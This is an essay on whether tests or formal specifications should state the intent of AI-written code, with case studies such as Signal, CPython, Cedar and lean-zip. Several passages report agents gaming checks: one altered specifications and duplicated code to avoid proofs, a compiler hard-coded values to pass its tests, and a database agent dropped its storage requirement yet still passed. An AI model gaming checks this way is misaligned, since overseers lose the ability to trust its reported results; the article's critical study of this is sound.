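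The guarantee also depends on the harness. A proof that `parse_settings` is safe doesn't cover another function in the library that no harness calls. The result applies to 239 entry points, and calling the 123 libraries "verified" without saying so would be misleading. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains more generally that people mean very different things when they call software formally verified.

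A harness can state more of the intent if its author adds assertions. For a compression library, it might compress the input, decompress the result and check that this gives back the original:

```c
size_t n = compress(data, size, packed);
size_t m = decompress(packed, n, unpacked);
assert(m == size && memcmp(data, unpacked, size) == 0);
```

A failed assertion counts as an abnormal exit, so a proof that this harness never crashes would also prove that compression loses no data. The same few lines would serve as both a property-based test and a formal specification. A developer can write them in a few minutes, plus the time to write the code that allocates memory for `packed` and `unpacked`, but the proof takes much more work.

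Two other properties in the study come closer to full intent. For one of them, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. People had already agreed on that intent and written it down, though in English.

For the other, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and proved with Verus that it matched a formal specification of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. That specification could itself be wrong, and checking it took many tests, as at Amazon. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the disagreements were all known edge cases.

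### Signal's compiled code

Google DeepMind attempted something between a no-crash proof and a full specification. As Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report, its AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. (Some press reports give more than six million lines.)

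Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents produced the proofs. Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. If that means 1% of the Lean text, they still had to review some 30,000 lines, more than three times the length of seL4's C code. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 300 hours to read it. Reviewing a security protocol's specification is also slow because a single missing case can make the guarantee worthless.

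According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover only selected guarantees for a small program that uses Signal's library to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. They don't cover group chats or the rest of the library. Proofs about encryption also normally rely on the unproven assumption that attackers can't solve certain mathematical problems.

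DeepMind tested the method by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the agents produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure, which is more informative than a failed proof. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were of a known kind.

Signal itself is working with Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation on another verification project, Signal Shot. The project covers the protocol and its Rust source code, so its results apply to the compiled program only if the Rust compiler is correct. However, people can read statements about source code more easily than statements about machine instructions.

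### Bugs found on the way to a proof

Failed proofs have been at least as useful as successful ones. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed in the OSS-Fuzz libraries, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of its memory.

This shows that years of random testing can leave many bugs of exactly the kind it is designed to find. It doesn't show that a dollar spent on proof finds more bugs than a dollar spent on fuzzing, because fuzzing had already removed the easy bugs from these libraries, often over years, and the proofs had only the hard ones left to find.

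Writing a precise description can also expose bugs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. Python has a reference manual but no exact definition, so the agents tested each translation against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent had to approve the result.

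By 9 November this had produced 613,318 lines of Lean for 4,071 functions, about 150 lines each, and covered 16% of CPython. It also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe how ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Many bugs of this kind involve situations the manual hardly mentions, such as an object that changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for it. A person writing tests has to think of such a case, whereas a proof can't be completed without covering every one.

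Finding bugs doesn't require a finished or even a formal proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code development, had Opus 5.5 formalise a related product in Lean and TLA+ from a couple of short prompts. This led to 16 sets of fixes. They call the result good news but note that it doesn't establish that the code is now correct.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find logic bugs, which break a program's implicit rules without necessarily crashing it. A proof that a program never crashes would miss many of these bugs. The simplest methods worked best. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), these were having an agent review the code and having it attempt an informal proof, in which each step that fails may indicate a bug.

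An attempt to prove that safe Rust code can't misuse memory produced dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after the system has freed it, because of a compiler bug more than seven years old. The study also found over 100 flaws in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. An informal proof may therefore be the better choice for someone who mainly wants to find bugs, although it gives no guarantee once the bugs are gone.

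### The cost of saying what to prove

Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing the proof to writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with both, but the projects above support their conclusion. The Anthropic and Theorem project covered 123 libraries by using a property that required saying almost nothing about what the code was meant to do. The DeepMind project covered one program, and its experts had to choose the guarantees.

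An executable specification can be short even when the code is long. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* describes a customer with a 1,500-page specification and an old program that was slow and full of bugs. Theorem produced 16,000 lines of new code, which the customer used without reading, relying instead on an executable specification of a few hundred lines and a tool that checked the code against it.

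This is the company's own account of a success, and readers have to trust that the hardest step, condensing 1,500 pages into a few hundred lines, lost nothing important. If the specification has 300 lines, each line stands for five pages of the original on average. Reading 300 lines instead of 16,000 saves a lot of effort, but only if the reader can tell what the specification leaves out.

Writing a specification costs less now that models can produce a first draft for a few cents. Some checks have also become cheaper. Silva and colleagues found that an agent can show, for well under a dollar, whether a contract allows more than one answer. But someone still has to decide whether a second answer is acceptable, and people often judge that badly from the logic alone.

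### What a change costs

Suppose the person who asked for `Leftmost` now wants the last match instead of the first. In the specification, one line changes:

```dafny
ensures pos != -1 ==> forall i :: pos < i < a.Length ==> a[i] != k
```

In a test suite, every test with a repeated match needs a new expected answer. The answer for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] changes from 1 to 3, while the answer for an absent k stays the same. If 20 of 50 tests have repeated matches, someone has to correct those 20 answers and recognize that the other 30 are still right. A model can do this in seconds, but it may just run the new code and copy the output into the tests.

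If instead the intent stays the same and a programmer replaces binary search with a faster method, the contract doesn't need to change, and neither do the tests if they check only results. The proof, however, needs new invariants.

For hand-written proofs, this extra work could be large enough to give teams a strong reason to leave working code alone. The seL4 team once added a system call that combined several existing ones, which took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but touched assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

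An agent can try to repair the proof after each change, much as it first wrote it. No study appears to have measured how much work this takes over years of development. Faria and colleagues noticed that repeated repairs leave proofs cluttered with unnecessary steps, which could build up. Their tool removes generated lines one piece at a time and keeps each deletion only if Dafny still accepts the program and takes no longer to do so.

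Proofs about compiled code need redoing more often than proofs about source code. A new compiler version can change the instructions even when the source hasn't changed, and the old proof then doesn't apply to the new program. A specification taken from a fuzz harness stays the same, so redoing the proof takes only computer time.

### Comparing this with the cost of tests

Nobody appears to have measured the full cost of both tests and proofs for the same software. The available figures cover only parts of it. For example, Polikarpova and colleagues spent five person-weeks on stronger contracts, and that work was useful without any proof.

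Agents now write property-based tests too. In one experiment, Anthropic had an agent examine over 100 popular Python packages. It found a bug in a NumPy function that generates random numbers, but its proposed fix was wrong. The researchers traced the fault to a numerically unstable calculation and corrected it themselves, so finding the bug took less human work than fixing it. Maintainers who receive hundreds of reports, whether from tests or from proofs, have to do the same diagnosis and repair for each one.

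Tests also take more work than they seem to if someone checks them carefully. OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks took more than 800 reviews by engineers. Most test suites are never checked this carefully, but a specification for a payment system probably would be. Part of the difference in work between specifications and tests comes from how carefully people check them.

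## Should tests, specifications or both state the intent?

Almost everyone in this debate wants to keep both tests and specifications. They disagree about which should take precedence when the two conflict, and about how much software has an intent that can be written in logic. Advocates of specifications mostly have encryption, compression and databases in mind, while sceptics think more about user interfaces and the many programs that have never had a specification.

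### The case for specifications

The argument has four steps:

1. Models write code faster than people can review it.
2. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose.
3. Models have made proofs cheap.
4. Stating precisely what a program should do is easier than writing an efficient version of it.

If all four hold, a person should write or approve a specification and leave the code and the proof to the model.

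Lahiri relies mainly on the first step, and concludes that turning informal intent into something a computer can check is the key challenge for reliable AI coding. Lahiri counts even an approved example test as formalised intent. At the other extreme, a system called 3DGen turned English standards for 20 network formats into specifications in a special-purpose language, and a compiler generated verified parsers from them.

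Results so far mostly concern self-contained functions. Lahiri lists as an open problem what a postcondition would mean for a machine learning pipeline, or for code that responds to events as they arrive. Most programming changes existing software, so the intent also includes everything the change should leave alone.

Kleppmann argues that developers skip proofs because, for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. As an invented example, suppose a program's bugs would cost $50,000, a specification costs $10,000 and a proof by hand costs $200,000, so nobody would pay for the proof. If a model cuts the cost of the proof to $2,000, the total falls to $12,000 and verification is worthwhile. It would still not be worthwhile if the specification took $60,000 of expert time. Kleppmann also suggests that users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. A developer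 may therefore refuse to pay for a proof even when it would save users and developers together more than it costs.

A shortcut can keep the specification easy to write, according to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* De Moura, who created Lean, suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having the model prove that a fast one always gives the same answer. For the leftmost-position task, the slow program could be this:

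```python
def leftmost_simple(a, k):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if a[i] == k:
            return i
    return -1
```

The specification for binary search is then that `leftmost(a, k) == leftmost_simple(a, k)` for every sorted list `a`, which any Python programmer can read. Using a simple program as the specification works less well when several answers are right. For example, a simple program for ordering tasks returns one valid order, and the fast program would have to return the same one even if another order is also valid.

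De Moura also argues that nobody can game a proof, whereas an AI-written C compiler hard-coded values to pass its tests. That holds only if the specification is faithful to the intent. Tan's model, for example, returned zero wherever a loose specification allowed it. De Moura imagines encryption code that passes every test but whose running time varies slightly with the secret key, which leaks information to an attacker. A proof about running time would catch this, but only if the specification required that running time not depend on the key.

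### Do wrong specifications defeat the argument against tests?

Amrollahi and colleagues want coding benchmarks to require proofs, because no finite test suite can establish that a program is right on every input. That limit on testing remains even when specifications are faulty. But a proof only establishes that a program meets its specification, which may not match what the person intended.

Suppose a bug affects one input in 10,000, and 5% of specifications would let it through:

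| Check | Chance of missing the bug |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random tests | 90% |
| 100,000 random tests | 0.005% |
| A proof | 5% |

On these invented figures, the large test suite is much better. But nobody will work out the right answers for 100,000 inputs by hand. Judging the outputs would require a general rule or a simple program, which is itself a specification, and a mistake in it would make the tests as unreliable as the proof. So the argument holds in a narrower form, which is that a person's handful of examples can't rule out rare bugs, and the methods that can do so depend on a general statement of intent, which may be wrong.

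Amrollahi and colleagues' main experiment doesn't show any incorrect programs passing the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for the 189 VERINA tasks, then tried to prove whether each program that passed the tests was correct or incorrect. It proved 29 correct and none incorrect, and couldn't settle the other 113. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the 113 are probably correct.

The experiment therefore measured models' weakness at proofs in early 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 proved every VeriContest theorem in October, which weakens the objection that benchmarks can't demand proofs. But a benchmark of short proofs can evidently saturate too, and escaping saturation was one reason for switching.

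They also formalised six SWE-bench bugs that the projects' own tests had missed. One was in SymPy, a mathematics library, in code that generates derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so it accepted [1, 0] as a derangement of [1, 0]. Their specification excludes this for every list a and candidate p:

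accepts(a, p) ⟹ a and p differ at every position

A function that accepts nothing would also satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues chose the one-way arrow deliberately, because they wanted to target only the known bug. Two tests do about as well against that bug:

```python
assert not accepts([1, 0], [1, 0])
assert accepts([1, 0], [0, 1])
```

Either test catches the mistake, and the second also rules out the function that accepts nothing. The specification would be more useful for catching a mistake on some other list that nobody has thought of.

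The case for specifications is strongest for benchmarks, where experts can review a specification once and then grade every later model against it. A person who wants a single script gets much less from the same effort.

### The case for caution

In *Test, don't (just) verify* (December 2025), Keles objected that most programs have no formal specification, and many have no informal one either. In practice, the program is its own specification, as Amazon found when it replaced its authorization engine.

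Some requirements call for measurement. Whether one algorithm runs faster than another on a particular processor depends on hardware details that nobody has modelled well, but anyone can run both and time them. Tests are also good at showing that a statement is false, which a failed proof attempt often doesn't do.

By November 2026, Keles was very optimistic about formal verification but still distrusted claims that a system was "formally verified". A bug report gives people something definite to check, but to believe a claim of verification they have to trust the definitions, the formal model of the program and the prover. Reputation used to offer some protection, because researchers who spent years on a proof were unlikely to have proved something trivial. Models can now produce claims of verification in bulk.

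This comparison is a little unfair because it sets a failed test against a successful proof. A passing test suite encourages people to believe that the code also works on inputs the tests don't cover, and to judge that, they have to notice which inputs are missing. Human reviewers approved the SWE-bench Verified tests that later audits found faulty. A failed proof sometimes yields a counterexample that is as easy to check as a bug report.

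Keles's point about user-facing software is harder to answer. An engine or a database has a fairly clean mathematical description, but a car seat or a user interface also depends on taste, guidelines and what people ask for. Engineers can prove particular facts about an interface, but Keles doubts that it has a single notion of correctness to prove.

### An attempt to write only specifications

In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (September 2026) reported trying the specification-first approach for the software company Tweag. Spiwack wrote the specifications and a few types in Rocq, and a coding agent wrote nearly all the code and all the proofs.

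The program was a small SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For "(a or b) and not a", it should find that a is false and b is true. The specification requires that any values the solver returns satisfy the formula, and that it reports that no such values exist only when none do.

The agent was good at proofs. It added missing intermediate results in other files, repaired proofs after the code changed, and explained with counterexamples why a statement couldn't be proved. But several things went wrong:

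- The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack left parts out. The agent took a long time to prove or fail to prove each version.
- The agent altered specifications and assumed results that it should have proved. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a change was correct.
- The specifications didn't cover how the algorithm worked, so Spiwack still had to read the code carefully, and much of it was slow.
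- The command-line interface and the code that reads formulas had no useful specification.
- One proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines, and Spiwack no longer understood what was in it.

Spiwack guesses that the proofs cost about 100 times as much to generate as the code. A week's allowance of model use usually ran out in under two days. The whole process was much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but probably slower than writing the program alone.

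This was one small project by one expert, with nothing to compare it against. Some of the problems were avoidable. A grader that restores the original statements, like the one in *Vero*, would have caught the altered specifications. The agent itself could also have proposed the invariant, since only the two halves of the solver's specification express what a user wants.

The claim that the values found satisfy the formula hardly needs a proof, because the program can substitute them and check. Only the claim that no values exist is hard to check at run time.

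### A proved model and a tested program

Amazon combines the two approaches in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. One rule might permit people to read the lists they own, and another might forbid interns to create lists. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe the method:

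1. The developers write a simple, runnable model of Cedar in Lean. It had 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 for the production code.
2. They prove properties of the model, such as that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule.
3. They write the fast production version in Rust.
4. A tool generates random rules, data and requests and runs both versions on them. If the answers differ, at least one version is wrong.
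5. Property-based tests cover the parts that have no model. For example, printing a rule as text and reading it back should give the same rule.

Step 4 follows de Moura's idea of using a simple program as the specification, but uses tests instead of a proof to check that the two versions agree.

If the tool generated rules independently of the data, they would mostly refer to things that don't exist and would test little except the error handling. It therefore first generates a schema that lists the kinds of users, resources and actions, then data that fits the schema, and finally rules and requests that use the data. A second generator produces some badly formed conditions to test the error handling.

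By 2024 the developers had found 25 bugs this way:

| Method | Bugs | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and its proofs | 4 | The validator, which checks rules for type errors before use |
| Comparing the production code with the model | 10 | 6 in evaluating rules and requests, 4 in the validator |
| Property-based tests | 11 | 8 in reading, printing or formatting rules, 3 in the validator |

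The tests covered much more code than the proofs, including whole components that had no model, so these counts don't mean that testing is five times as effective as proof. One of the four bugs found by proof could make the validator run forever, and Disselkoen and colleagues think it would have been difficult to find by testing.

Amazon now runs about 100 million comparisons a night and doesn't release a version until the two programs agree, according to Pant (2026) in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*. If a bug affects one generated input in a billion, one night's tests have about a 10% chance of catching it, and 30 nights of fresh inputs have about a 95% chance. No amount of testing will catch a bug that the generator can't trigger. The comparison also misses any misunderstanding that the developers built into both programs, although a short model makes such a mistake easier to notice.

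Disselkoen and colleagues considered directly proving the Rust code correct, but the tools of the time couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. Such tools now work for some production code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes Lean proofs about new Rust code in the encryption library that Windows uses.

### A proof as a limit on an optimising agent

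Agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and De Moura explains that it had to pass zlib's existing tests before they proved anything about it. Those tests checked that the library behaved as zlib users already expected. The agents then proved that decompression restores the original data, but only for inputs under one gigabyte.

Nobody intended the size limit. De Moura calls it a by-product of how the agent built the proof, one that a human engineer would probably have removed. While the limit remains, the theorem doesn't cover a two-gigabyte backup.

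The theorem became more useful when agents began to make the program faster. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how an agent changes the code, Lean rechecks the proof, and a benchmark measures the speed. If the proof no longer works, the agent must repair it or drop the change. In one benchmark, the resulting version of lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

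Lorica contrasts this with an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer meeting the requirement to store data. The database still passed every test. Requiring a proof that data, once stored, can always be read back would have blocked that shortcut.

Code could take a similar shortcut and still satisfy the round-trip theorem by storing the data uncompressed, which the zlib format allows. The benchmark therefore has to measure output size as well as time.

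### Which software each side has in mind

De Moura lists encryption, core libraries, storage engines, parsers and compilers as the programs to verify first. Someone has often already stated the intent for these. For example, Microsoft derives its specifications for SymCrypt from published standards. Many programs can also share such a component, so one specification serves many users.

Speed also matters for this kind of software, and a complete specification lets agents pursue it aggressively. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026), agents wrote a program for a children's counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3 and "Buzz" multiples of 5. Their 1,053 lines of assembly code printed the sequence faster than the best human-written program on the same machine. One Lean theorem covers every byte of the output. Anyone can understand the rules of the game, although few people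 could review the code.

A website is closer to Keles's car seat. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site written entirely in Lean. Although Lean is designed for proofs, the developer proved only a few properties and defined a correct site as one that passes the official tests, some of which click through the pages in a real browser.

Many ordinary products contain both kinds of software. Lorica suggests that a payment system's specification could include the rules that money never disappears during a transfer and that nobody pays twice for one transaction. These rules are short, and breaking them is expensive. They don't help a customer who can't find the "pay" button, a problem the developer is more likely to discover by watching someone use the page.
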